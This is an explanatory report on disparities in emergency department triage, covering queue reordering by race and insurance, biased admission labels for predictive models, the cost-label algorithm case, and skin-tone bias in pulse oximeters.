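A low score does not always mean a longer wait in EDs that have a fast track for minor problems. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (Boley, Sidebottom and colleagues, 2022) studied one such ED in St. Paul, Minnesota. Nurses there could choose the fast track for patients at levels 3 to 5 who could walk, talk and sit in a recliner and did not seem critically ill.

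The researchers matched 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by White patients. They matched the visits on sex, age group, insurance type, complaint, time of arrival and whether any vital sign was abnormal.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| ESI level 1 to 3 | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| Sent to fast track | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Sent to fast track, among levels 1 to 3 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Sent to fast track, among levels 4 and 5 | 51.1% | 51.2% |
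| Average wait for a bed | 54.0 min | 57.5 min |

Most of the 4.1-percentage-point difference in fast-track use comes from the urgency scores. If nurses had sent Black patients at each level to the fast track as often as White patients, 22.1% of Black patients would still have gone there, because a larger share of them were scored at levels 4 and 5. The difference in scores accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.1 points.

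Boley and colleagues attribute Black patients' shorter waits to the fast track, but it can't fully explain them. The share of patients sent to the fast track was 4.1 percentage points higher among Black patients than White patients, which would have cut Black patients' average wait by only about three minutes even if fast-track patients had not waited at all. Among patients with chest pain, Black patients waited 19 minutes less than White patients, although the share sent to the fast track was only 3.3 percentage points higher.

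The study had no independent measure of how ill the patients were, so it can't prove that the lower scores were wrong. Language may also account for some of the gap, because about 5% of the Black patients needed an interpreter, while the researchers excluded White patients who did.

If the scores were too low, the harm would come from the care patients received rather than the wait. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners run the fast track and typically involve a physician when a patient is at level 3 or above, is likely to need admission or requires advanced imaging. A patient the nurse wrongly places at level 4 may get a fast-track recliner sooner but never see a doctor.

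## Patients passed over in the queue

Even when triage scores are correct, patients can get beds in an unfair order, because the person who assigns each free bed may not follow the scores.

### The queue rule

In the two Yale EDs that Sangal and colleagues studied, the usual rule was to call patients with the most urgent ESI level first and, within a level, whoever arrived earliest. Staff pass over a patient when they call someone before them who is less urgent, or who is equally urgent but arrived later.

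| Patient, in order of arrival | ESI level | Correct place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3rd |
| B | 4 | 5th |
| C | 3 | 4th |
| D | 4 | 6th |
| E | 2 | 1st |
| F | 2 | 2nd |

The next free bed should go to E. If the nurse calls C instead, she passes over and delays three patients: E and F, who are more urgent than C, and A, who is equally urgent and arrived earlier. B arrived before C but is less urgent, so she does not pass over B.

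### Two emergency departments at Yale

Across 314,763 visits between July 2017 and February 2020, 28.8% of patients were passed over at least once, 22.7% were taken ahead of someone who should have gone first, and 53.2% were treated in the correct order. (These shares total more than 100% because about 5% of patients were both passed over and taken early.) Most of the reordering happened within a single ESI level. Of all patients, 24.8% were passed over for someone equally urgent and 14.2% for someone less urgent.

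| Patients | Passed over at least once | Times passed over, adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.1% | – |
| Black | 30.2% | 1.05 |
| Hispanic | 33.7% | 1.05 |
| Private insurance | 30.5% | – |
| Medicaid | 32.4% | 1.11 |
| English-speaking | 28.4% | – |
| Spanish-speaking | 33.5% | 1.06 |

A ratio of 1.05 means that for every 100 times staff pass over White patients, they pass over a comparable group of Black patients 105 times. The model adjusts for age, sex, ESI level, staffing, crowding and time of arrival. It also adjusts race, language and insurance for one another, so the ratio for Black patients leaves out any disadvantage that comes from being on Medicaid. The ratios multiply for someone in several of these groups, so a Hispanic patient who speaks Spanish and has Medicaid would be passed over about 24% more often (1.05 × 1.06 × 1.11) than a White, English-speaking patient with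 private insurance.

The gaps are wider for being called early than for being passed over. The odds of going ahead of someone else were 6% lower for Black patients and 13% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and 19% lower for Medicaid patients than for privately insured ones. One would expect this pattern if staff favour some patients when they depart from the rule. When staff call a patient early, everyone ahead of that patient under the rule loses a place, regardless of race, so favouring some patients has only a small effect on how often each group is passed over.

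Among 10,634 of the most urgent arrivals, such as patients with a cardiac arrest, a stroke or a gunshot wound, the study found no significant association between social group and being passed over. Sangal and colleagues attribute this to the fixed protocols for such emergencies. They may be right, but this sample is one-thirtieth the size of the full one, so its margins of error should be at least five times as wide. In the full sample, the estimated ratio for Black patients was between 1.03 and 1.07, a gap too small for the study to detect with margins that wide.

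Losing their place in the queue was linked to only small differences in patients' measured outcomes. Their odds of leaving before their care was complete were 3% higher if a less urgent patient had overtaken them and 2% higher if an equally urgent one had. The 3% result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers changed how many unusually busy and quiet periods they excluded. The link with leaving early may also not be causal, because people who wait a long time have more chances both to lose their place and to give up. Patients overtaken by equally urgent people also had 1% higher odds of ending up in a hallway bed. The study found no clear link with returning to the ED within 72 hours or with needing a higher level of care while boarding.

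### Level-3 patients in one waiting room

Lin, Argon and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in emergency department prioritization and rooming of patients*, made a tighter comparison at a large teaching hospital in the south-eastern United States. They included only the 15,781 visits in 2019 by adults who walked in and whom nurses placed at ESI level 3. A patient counted as prioritised if staff gave them a room at least 15 minutes before someone who had entered the waiting room earlier.

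Staff moved 11.5% of White patients and 9.1% of Black patients ahead of others in the queue. After adjustment for age, complaint, past illness, crowding and time, Black patients had 25% lower odds of being moved ahead than White patients. Their odds were 36% lower when the researchers compared each prioritised patient only with the people that patient had overtaken. These patients had all been in the same waiting room at the same time, so differences in crowding or staffing could not affect the result.

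Hispanic ethnicity made no clear difference in either model. But the models also included an "other" race group about as large as the Hispanic group, and patients in it had 44% lower odds than White patients in the matched comparison. The two groups probably overlap, so the race variable may have accounted for a gap that affected Hispanic patients.

Lin and colleagues had no data on patients' vital signs and no nurses' notes, so unrecorded signs complicate their study, as they do studies of triage scores.

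### England on unexpectedly busy days

Francetic and colleagues tried to work around this problem using about 11 million English visits from 2017/18. They needed to because their data had no triage levels, and the diagnoses they relied on instead were missing or unusable for about 41% of visits.

For each patient, the researchers counted how many earlier arrivals and how many later arrivals staff saw first. Between initial assessment and treatment, the average patient waited behind 10.1 earlier arrivals and 5.4 later ones. Without triage levels, the researchers could not tell which later arrivals were rightly seen first because their cases were more urgent.

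They then looked at how the queue changed when an ED received more patients than expected. They worked out each ED's normal attendance by month and day of the week, and measured how far each day departed from it. People do not choose when to fall ill, so patients on an unexpectedly busy Tuesday should resemble those on other Tuesdays that month. The data support this, as the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 29.2% of patients on the quietest third of days and 29.3% on the busiest third. If a group is no less ill on busy days than on quiet ones, unrecorded differences in illness seem unable to explain why it falls further behind when the ED is busy, which makes staff decisions the likelier cause.

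The argument has a gap because the same difference in illness can affect waits more on a busy day. If group B's patients are slightly less ill than others, this hardly affects their waits on a quiet day, when staff see everyone promptly. On a busy day, staff rightly hold back milder cases, so group B's patients wait longer than others even though they are no less ill than before. The researchers found similar patterns in separate analyses of patients with fractures, heart conditions and gastrointestinal conditions. This supports the argument a little, but each category includes both mild and severe cases.

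A day one standard deviation busier than expected added about six minutes to the wait for treatment. The table shows how much worse each deprivation group did than the least deprived fifth, and how much worse each ethnic group did than White patients.

| | Extra minutes | Extra earlier arrivals seen first | Extra later arrivals seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth, normal day | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
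| Added on a busy day | 0.2 (could be chance) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Asian patients, normal day | 0.6 (could be chance) | 0.15 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Added on a busy day | −0.2 (could be chance) | 0.19 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Black patients, normal day | 0.7 (could be chance) | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Added on a busy day | 0.1 (could be chance) | 0.21 | 0.03 (could be chance) |

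The only ethnic group with a significantly longer wait was a mixed category of Chinese and other patients, at 0.7 minutes.

The clearest ethnic difference was that, on busy days, Asian and Black patients moved ahead of earlier arrivals less often than White patients did. On average, about 0.2 more earlier arrivals stayed ahead of them. This resembles the American findings. It does not mean that anyone jumped the queue, since earlier arrivals are supposed to go first when patients are equally urgent.

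Oddly, though, the extra people ahead added almost no time to the wait. The average patient waited 64 minutes behind about 15.5 people, or roughly four minutes per person, so 0.21 more people should have added nearly a minute. The estimated added wait for Black patients is 0.07 minutes, and the margin of error rules out anything above about half a minute.

Hospital size might explain this. A surge of one standard deviation brings more people to a large ED than to a small one, but a large ED also gets through them faster. If Black and Asian patients tend to use large city EDs, on busy days they will have more people ahead of them without waiting longer, even if staff treat everyone alike. The main models do not allow for this because they use the same surge effect for every ED. When Francetic and colleagues split the hospitals into thirds by their share of Black or Asian patients, the effect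 was close to zero in the lowest and highest thirds. Francetic and colleagues suggest that staff in diverse hospitals are used to minority patients, while staff who rarely see them take extra care. This explanation seems strained, since a similar one could fit almost any pattern.

Francetic and colleagues write in their abstract that women, ethnic minorities and people from deprived areas "are all systematically deprioritised", especially when EDs are busy, but they later call the effects "very mild". "Systematically" is defensible for deprived patients if it means regularly rather than severely. They waited behind about 0.3 more people than patients from the least deprived areas, which is 2% of the average number, and waited about 2% longer. The word also fits women, who waited 1.5 minutes longer than men. It is too strong for ethnic minorities, whose disadvantage appears mainly in a count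 that hospital size could distort.

The study by Francetic and colleagues does not seem to have appeared in a journal. In June 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed only the 2024 working paper, in which the researchers promised further tests with models better suited to count data.

### Crowding

Staff can pass a patient over only when others are waiting, so this kind of disparity requires some crowding. At the hospital that Lin and colleagues studied, each extra minute in the average wait raised patients' odds of being taken ahead of their turn by 1.7%, so an extra half hour would raise them by about two thirds.

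Crowding can widen the gap between Black and White patients even if staff behave as before. Suppose staff pass over the average White patient once on a quiet evening and four times on a busy one. If they pass over Black patients 5% more often on both evenings, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.20 extra times per patient. More worryingly, crowding may also increase that percentage, because hurried staff rely more on assumptions about groups.

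The most striking evidence that patients are passed over concerns waits for ward beds rather than the waiting room. In *Rationing by Race*, Singh and Venkataramani (2022) examined 107,000 admissions to two hospitals in the south-eastern United States. As the hospitals filled up, deaths rose among Black patients but not among White patients. At 90–95% occupancy, the increase in mortality was about 15% greater for Black patients. Their waits for a ward bed also lengthened more. Singh and Venkataramani report in the paper's latest abstract that sicker Black patients waited longer than healthier White patients at almost all levels of occupancy. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

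Singh and Venkataramani measured sickness by an index of chronic conditions that predicts death, which differs from how urgently someone needs a bed. Some of the sicker patients may have been waiting for a scarcer kind of bed, which could explain part of the difference in waits but would not easily explain why only Black patients' mortality rose. Patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, for whom doctors have a clearer course of action, showed no such increase. This fits the idea that disparities grow where staff must rely on judgement with little time.

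English evidence on waits for treatment suggests that crowding plays a smaller role. The University of Manchester reported that deprived patients who arrived by ambulance waited longer even in less crowded departments, and Francetic and colleagues describe the gap as growing only slightly at busy times. In their data, the extra delay for deprived patients on busy days could be due to chance. Crowding probably widens existing gaps in waiting times more than it creates them.

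### Innocent explanations

Staff sometimes call a patient out of order because the free room suits only certain complaints, not because that patient has a stronger claim to be seen. The hospital studied by Lin and colleagues had a room for eye complaints, and staff prioritised 23% of eye patients, more than twice the overall rate. Excluding those patients did not change the main results, but the study could not fully account for other complaints that may need a private room.

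Staff may also be trying to spread the work. Lin and colleagues cite Batt and Terwiesch, who argued that nurses sometimes send an easier case to a doctor who already has several severe ones. In Canada, however, Ding et al. found in *Patient Prioritization in ED Triage Systems* that complexity was not a major criterion in deciding which patient went next.

When boarding patients occupy most of the beds, it can make sense to call someone who will soon go home, because a patient who needs admission might block the bed for hours. Li, Sun and Hong, in *Who Is Next*, studied how staff at a large Canadian hospital choose between patients at the same triage level under such conditions. But favoring patients who will leave quickly would probably help Black patients. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Demographic Disparities in Emergency Department Disposition Decisions*,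 found that doctors at a large teaching hospital were less likely to admit Black patients than White patients, so a nurse choosing on this basis would likely call Black patients early more often.

A patient can also get worse while waiting. In Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines*, Rohit Sangal gives the example of someone who has a seizure in the waiting room and rightly moves up the queue. It is hard to see why Black or Medicaid patients would get worse less often than others of the same age and urgency level, particularly if they wait longer.

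Pressure from other people is a more plausible explanation. A relative may complain to the nurse, or a family doctor may phone ahead. Yale's records did not show whether relatives had intervened. The nurse has good reason to act if a relative reports a new symptom, but a patient whose relative is merely persistent moves up the queue without a medical need. Either way, patients who come alone, speak little English or have no regular doctor wait longer, so a disparity arises even if the nurse is unbiased.

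Insurance had the largest ratio at Yale, although staff there usually do not know how a patient is insured. Missing diagnoses in patients' records could help explain this. Hazar Khidir, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News that people on Medicaid may struggle to find a doctor who accepts it. They then arrive with fewer recorded diagnoses and look healthier than they are.

Sangal and colleagues suggest software that alerts staff when they call a patient out of order and prompts them to give a reason. Where staff answered honestly, the records would show how often the reason was a seizure, the need for a special room or an insistent relative. The existing figures also date from before Yale began using machine learning in triage.

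## Hospital admission as a measure of need

Nurses set the triage levels and largely decide the order of the queue. A model that predicts admission is trained on a doctor's decision, hours later, to admit the patient to a ward or send them home. Admission is a convenient label because hospitals record the outcome of nearly every visit, but it is biased if doctors admit equally ill patients from different groups at different rates. Whether they do is the main test of the argument's second premise, that the label or the inputs record unequal decisions.

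### The decision inside the label

Suppose, to simplify, that each patient either needs a bed or doesn't. The probability *p* that the hospital admits a patient is then:

*p* = *n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × *b*

Here *n* is the probability that the patient needs a bed. Doctors admit a fraction *a* of the patients who need a bed and a fraction *b* of those who do not. A model trained on admissions estimates *p*, the probability of admission, rather than *n*. If *a* or *b* differs between groups, the model can give different scores to patients with the same need.

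Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who need a hospital bed. Doctors admit 90% of those 200 in group A and 75% in group B, and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need a bed | 200 | 200 |
| Admitted | 180 | 150 |
| Sent home despite needing a bed | 20 | 50 |
| Average risk the model learns | 18% | 15% |

A model that can tell the groups apart learns average admission risks of 18% and 15% for equal need, while one that can't learns 16.5% for both. The first model's predictions accurately forecast what doctors will do, so it is well calibrated in both groups, and a fairness score based on the same admissions can also miss the problem.

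The bias matters most near a cut-off. If staff act on any score above 40%, a patient in group A reaches the cut-off with a 44% chance of needing a bed (0.40 / 0.90), while a patient in group B reaches it only with a 53% chance (0.40 / 0.75).

The same 180 and 150 admissions could also arise in other ways. Perhaps only 150 patients in each group need a bed, and doctors admit all of them plus 30 people from group A who would have been fine at home. Group B's scores would still be lower for equal need, but the doctors' mistake would be over-admitting group A. Or perhaps 180 patients in group A and 150 in group B need a bed, and the label isn't biased. Admission counts alone can't distinguish these cases.

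### How a long wait affects the label

An admission predictor uses hospital admission as its label, so unequal waits bias the label only if they change who gets admitted. If group B waited an hour longer than group A, but nobody left, nobody got worse and doctors examined everyone equally thoroughly, the hospital would record the same admissions as if both groups had waited equally long.

Admission data can understate need when patients leave without being seen. These patients may appear in the data as "not admitted", the same as patients whom a doctor examined and found well. Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen*, counted 15,473 such departures among 170,536 visits to an Ottawa ED, or 9.1%.

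Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need a bed. Of those 200, 5% in group A and 10% in group B leave before doctors decide whether to admit them. If doctors admit 90% of those who stay from either group, they admit 171 patients from group A and 162 from group B. A model trained on these admissions learns rates of 17.1% and 16.2%, although the groups have the same need and no doctor treated them differently. Real gaps from this source are probably smaller, since very ill patients seem less likely to leave.

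A simple admitted-or-not label hides other outcomes besides leaving, and a model trained on it would class a patient who died in the ED as someone who didn't need a bed. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* uses a public dataset of adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which developers can also use to train predictors. Of the 251,509 visits that did not end in admission, about 9% also did not end in an ordinary discharge home. These include 5,826 visits in which the patient left without being seen, 5,359 in which the patient left at some other point, 6,436 that ended in a transfer and 61 that ended in death.

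Developers can drop these visits, as Coggan and colleagues did with the 1.6% of visits to the Boston children's ED that ended in neither admission nor discharge. This avoids false labels, but it leaves the training data without the patients who gave up and left.

Delay can also make patients sicker, which has the opposite effect on the label. If ten group B patients who could have gone home instead get worse while waiting and need admission, the group's admissions rise from 150 to 160. The model then gives group B higher scores because the hospital made its patients wait. Gaps of a few minutes probably cause few such admissions.

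Finally, a low triage score may lead doctors to order fewer tests, and doctors who order fewer tests find fewer reasons to admit. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) treats undertesting as a source of label bias in clinical machine learning. At the Boston children's ED, Hispanic children were less likely than comparable White children to have imaging, and both Black and Hispanic children were less likely to get intravenous medicines. But the rate at which doctors ordered laboratory tests did not differ significantly.

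Evidence from Leicester, in the English Midlands, is stronger. Martin, Coats and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnicity and outcomes for patients with gastrointestinal disorders attending an emergency department*, studied 34,337 people with digestive disorders. Staff carried out at least one investigation for 89.5% of White patients, 83.3% of Asian patients and 79.2% of Black patients. After adjustment for age, sex, year, vital signs and neighbourhood deprivation, the odds of having an investigation were 20% lower for Asian patients and 33% lower for Black patients than for White patients. Fewer tests may have led to fewer admissions, but the causation could also run the other way, because doctors who have already decided to admit someone may order extra tests for the ward team.

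### Admission rates in Boston and Leicester

In all three datasets, doctors admitted a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients.

| Patients | Group | Admitted | Adjusted odds, relative to White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston adults, 2011–2019 | White | 41.6% | – |
| | Black | 26.9% | 0.74 |
| | Hispanic | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| | Asian | 29.6% | 0.87 |
| Boston children, 2019–2024 | White | 25.5% | – |
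| | Black | 12.5% | 0.77 |
| | Hispanic | 12.2% | 0.80 |
| | Asian | 18.3% | 0.95 (could be chance) |
| Leicester, digestive disorders, 2018–2021 | White | 60.7% | – |
| | Black | 40.2% | 0.60 |
| | Asian | 45.2% | 0.63 |

An odds ratio of 0.74 means that if a White patient has a 50% chance of admission, a comparable Black patient has about a 43% chance. This difference is large enough to affect a predictor's scores, provided the patients really are comparable.

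That is doubtful for the Boston adults. The study's list of adjustment factors includes complaint, vital signs, triage score and other illnesses, but not age. The odds of admission were more than four times as high for patients in their eighties as for those under 30. White ED patients in the region also tend to be older than Black ones, so age could account for much of the gap. The analysis also leaves out insurance and language, which the dataset records only for admitted patients. However, adjusting for the triage score may hide part of a disparity, because Black patients had 24% lower odds of an urgent score than White patients.

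The children's study is more convincing because it adjusts for age, insurance and language. It found that the racial gap in admission varied widely between types of patient. There was no significant gap among children with private insurance, but among children with abdominal pain, Black children's odds of admission were less than half those of White children. A developer therefore couldn't fix the label by raising every Black child's score by the same amount.

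Coggan and colleagues also trained a model to predict these admissions. Using only information available at the start of the visit, it scored a randomly chosen admitted child higher than a randomly chosen discharged child 92% of the time. This accuracy is impressive, but it measures how well the model predicts doctors' decisions. If those decisions were biased, a model could be just as accurate by predicting the bias.

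Martin and colleagues suggest that Leicester's doctors may have over-admitted White patients rather than under-admitted others. Many White patients were elderly, and staff may hesitate to send home someone who has no help there. They also found it reassuring that minority patients did not return more often. About 18% of patients in each of the White, Asian and Black groups made repeat visits.

The return figures are a weak check, because they count any repeat visit for a digestive disorder over four years, not just returns soon after discharge. They also miss patients who died or went to another hospital. The suggestion about elderly White patients may still be right. Age may also explain part of the gap because the model puts everyone aged 60 or over in one category, and the White patients in it could easily be older than the rest.

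The Leicester data also show a smaller gap by deprivation. After adjustment, the odds of admission were 10% lower for patients from the most deprived fifth of areas than for those from the middle fifth.

### Admissions per person and per visit

National English figures seem to show the opposite pattern. Toal and colleagues report that in 2019 the age-standardised admission rate for Asian people was 1.40 times the White rate, and that the Black rate was also well above the White rate. A Queen Mary University of London press release on Newswise describes a similar pattern among 203,182 adults admitted as emergencies to hospitals in east London. Among those aged 80 and over, non-White people made up 32.4% of admissions but 22.8% of the local population.

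These rates are admissions per resident, whereas a predictor is trained on admissions per ED visit. Suppose 1,000 White residents make 200 ED visits, 30% of which end in admission, while 1,000 Black residents make 350 visits, 24% of which end in admission. There would be 60 White admissions and 84 Black admissions, so the Black rate would be 1.4 times the White rate per resident but 0.8 times the White rate per visit. Toal and colleagues also counted planned admissions, which need not involve the ED.

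Even the population figures conflict. *Ethnic inequalities in hospital admissions in England* reports that, compared with White British people, the age-adjusted odds of admission were 12% lower for Indian people, 6% lower for Black African people and 28% higher for Pakistani people. Differences in how the studies classify ethnicity and count admissions may partly explain the conflict. Higher rates per resident don't show that an English predictor would overestimate Black and Asian patients' need.

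The direction of the bias still has to be measured in each place, because it can differ even within one hospital. At the Boston children's ED, Black children who lived nearby were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, and those who lived far away were less likely. White children whose families spoke Portuguese had 33% lower odds of admission than White English speakers. Among Black children, Portuguese speakers had higher odds than English speakers, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's estimate of 2.63 lies outside its printed range of 1.52 to 1.73.

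A hospital could check whether doctors under-admitted group B or over-admitted group A by following the patients it sends home. In the first version of the example, 20 of the 820 patients sent home from group A needed a bed (2.4%), compared with 50 of the 850 from group B (5.9%). Group B should then have more early deaths and more returns that end in admission. If doctors had instead over-admitted group A, no patient sent home from either group would have needed a bed. Real follow-up data are harder to interpret, because people in poorer health or with worse access to a GP may return more often even after a correct decision.

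### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias in health care comes from outside the ED. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

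The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help, and doctors considered those in the rest of the top 45%.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The program was fair in forecasting costs. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

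Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimated Black patients' illness. Possible reasons for the gap include trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' bias.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

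They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
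| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubled from the first label to the last, although any of the three could have seemed reasonable by overall measures of accuracy.

Doctors corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. This gives reason to doubt that triage nurses will catch a predictor's errors, although a nurse can see the patient and these doctors were mostly looking at records.

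The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported in 2019 that New York's regulators had told UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

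Later researchers used the same data to look for other remedies. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that if cost is the only available label, leaving out some inputs can make the scores fairer and more accurate as a measure of need. This can happen when an input mostly predicts who gets expensive care rather than who is ill. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for picking the least biased label using a sample of only 1,024 patients.

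*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) calls the cost case relevant to triage, and it is, because it shows that an accurate model can be badly biased if its label is biased. But it doesn't show how biased ED admissions are as a measure of need. A year's medical costs depend on whether someone can get care at all, whereas an ED patient has already reached the hospital. In the cost data, labels based on hospital and emergency care were also less biased than total costs.

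### Other labels

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question for developers about whether the outcome they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Every label available to an ED measures need imperfectly. The table shows the likely error in each label when staff tend to underestimate how ill a group's patients are.

| Label | What it depends on besides illness | Likely effect on the group's scores |
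|---|---|---|
| Admission | A doctor's judgement | Too low |
| Intensive care | Doctors' judgement and free beds | Too low, probably by less |
| Time-critical treatment | Someone recognising the emergency | Too low |
| Death | The quality and speed of care | Too high, if poor care causes deaths |

Admission to intensive care is probably less biased than ordinary admission, since the Boston children's data showed smaller racial gaps among patients who were clearly very ill. But few ED patients go to intensive care, so the label provides little information about the many patients between ESI levels 2 and 3, where nurses most need help.

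Receiving time-critical treatment, such as a ventilator or a clot-dissolving drug, is a label closer to the purpose of triage than admission, because these patients lose the most by waiting. Carreras Tartak and colleagues cite evidence that some racial groups receive such treatment later for heart attacks, strokes and appendicitis. The label still counts late treatment, but if staff overlook a stroke and don't treat it, the training data will record the patient as not having needed urgent care.

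Recording a death doesn't depend on a doctor's judgment, but treatment affects who dies. Suppose two groups of 200 patients are equally ill, but four die in group A and six in group B because group B gets slower care. A model trained to predict death would then give group B higher scores. This would move group B's patients up the queue, which might help correct the delay.

Using death as the measure also misses much of the need for urgent care. A patient whom doctors save by acting within minutes counts as a survivor, and so does one who spends five hours in severe pain with a kidney stone. A patient on palliative care may have a very high risk of death but little to gain from seeing a doctor sooner. In the east London data, minority patients were more likely to survive after admission than White patients, so a model trained on deaths could give them low scores even when they needed urgent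 treatment.

A combined label, counting anyone who received a time-critical treatment or died within a few days, seems the best choice for setting urgency. It would include at least some of the patients whose emergencies staff missed, but would still leave out those who survived with lasting damage. Clinicians could review a sample of records to find these patients, although they would be relying on notes written by the staff whose judgement was in question.

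### Forecasting beds

A bed manager could fairly object that recorded admissions are the right label for planning beds, because the manager needs to know how many patients doctors will admit tonight, not how many they should. In the example, doctors will admit 330 of the 2,000 patients. A model that correctly predicted need would forecast 400, and the hospital would reserve 70 beds that nobody used.

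The objection is correct for the total, and it is essentially UnitedHealth's defence. A forecast of costs is good for setting a budget, but using it to decide which patients got help caused the harm.

A hospital makes the same mistake if staff request ward beds early for patients with high scores, because group B's patients score lower for the same need and will wait longer for a bed. The forecast total can also cause harm if managers use it to decide how many beds to build or staff. It leaves out the 70 patients whom doctors wrongly sent home, so the hospital may have no room for them even if doctors start to recognise their need. The next version of the model may then learn from those refusals.

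A hospital can avoid most of this by using predicted admissions only for short-term totals and choosing a different label for anything that changes an individual patient's care. The argument for using predicted admissions to manage beds doesn't justify the Kaiser team's plan to show triage nurses the risk of admission, because that affects which patients are seen first.

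## Unequal information about patients

Even if its label measured need perfectly, a predictor could make more errors for groups whose input data are less accurate or less complete. Two equally ill patients may then get different scores only because the hospital has worse information about one of them.

### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. The device measures how much of each light the blood absorbs and uses this to estimate the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Testing a sample of arterial blood is more accurate, but too slow and painful for routine triage.

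*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 903 patients in English intensive care units. The study tested five cheap models that the NHS had given to Covid patients for use at home, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

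A small shift in pulse oximeter readings had a large effect on missed cases of low blood oxygen. When the true level was 92% or lower, the device showed a reassuring figure above 94% in 1% to 27% of measurements for patients with light skin and 8% to 62% for patients with dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. False alarms were less common for patients with dark skin.

All five devices read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. They also read about a point higher on dark skin, which therefore makes them more accurate for dark-skinned patients whose oxygen is high and less accurate for those whose oxygen is low.

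The gap may be smaller with hospital equipment. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, where the adjusted difference between patients with dark and light skin was 0.5 points. Readings were typically too low in every group, but a fifth were too high, and high readings were more likely in patients who were Black, had dark skin or had low oxygen.

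### Two patients with the same oxygen level

In the ESI, an adult oxygen reading below 92% is a warning sign. Suppose two patients each have a true level of 91%. The oximeter is right on average for the first, who has light skin, and reads an average of 1.5 points too high for the second, who has dark skin. Their average readings are 91% and 92.5%, so only the first is below the threshold.

Individual readings also vary at random. If the standard deviation is two points, the device misses the first patient's low oxygen 31% of the time and the second patient's 60% of the time.

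A predictor can pass the error on to its scores. Suppose it adds 1.2 to a patient's sum for a reading under 92%, and both patients' other inputs add up to −1.0. With their average readings, the first patient's predicted chance of admission is 55% and the second's is 27%. The gap would be smaller if the model used the reading itself instead of a threshold. If each point of oxygen changed the sum by 0.15, the scores would be about 55% and 49%.

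Oxygen readings may also matter more for some groups. In the model Coggan and colleagues trained on visits to the Boston children's ED, oxygen saturation influenced Black children's scores more than White children's.

### What regulators require

The international standard for oximeters measures accuracy only by root-mean-square error, requires data from only ten people, and sets no rule on skin tone. In the invented example, this error is modestly higher for dark skin than for light skin (2.5 points versus 2.0), which obscures the fact that the oximeter misses nearly twice as many cases in patients with dark skin. Martin and colleagues found the same weakness in real data.

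Manufacturers still advertise that measure. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a Philips sensor with an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". The sensor may well be good, but that figure alone can't show that it detects low oxygen equally well in everyone.

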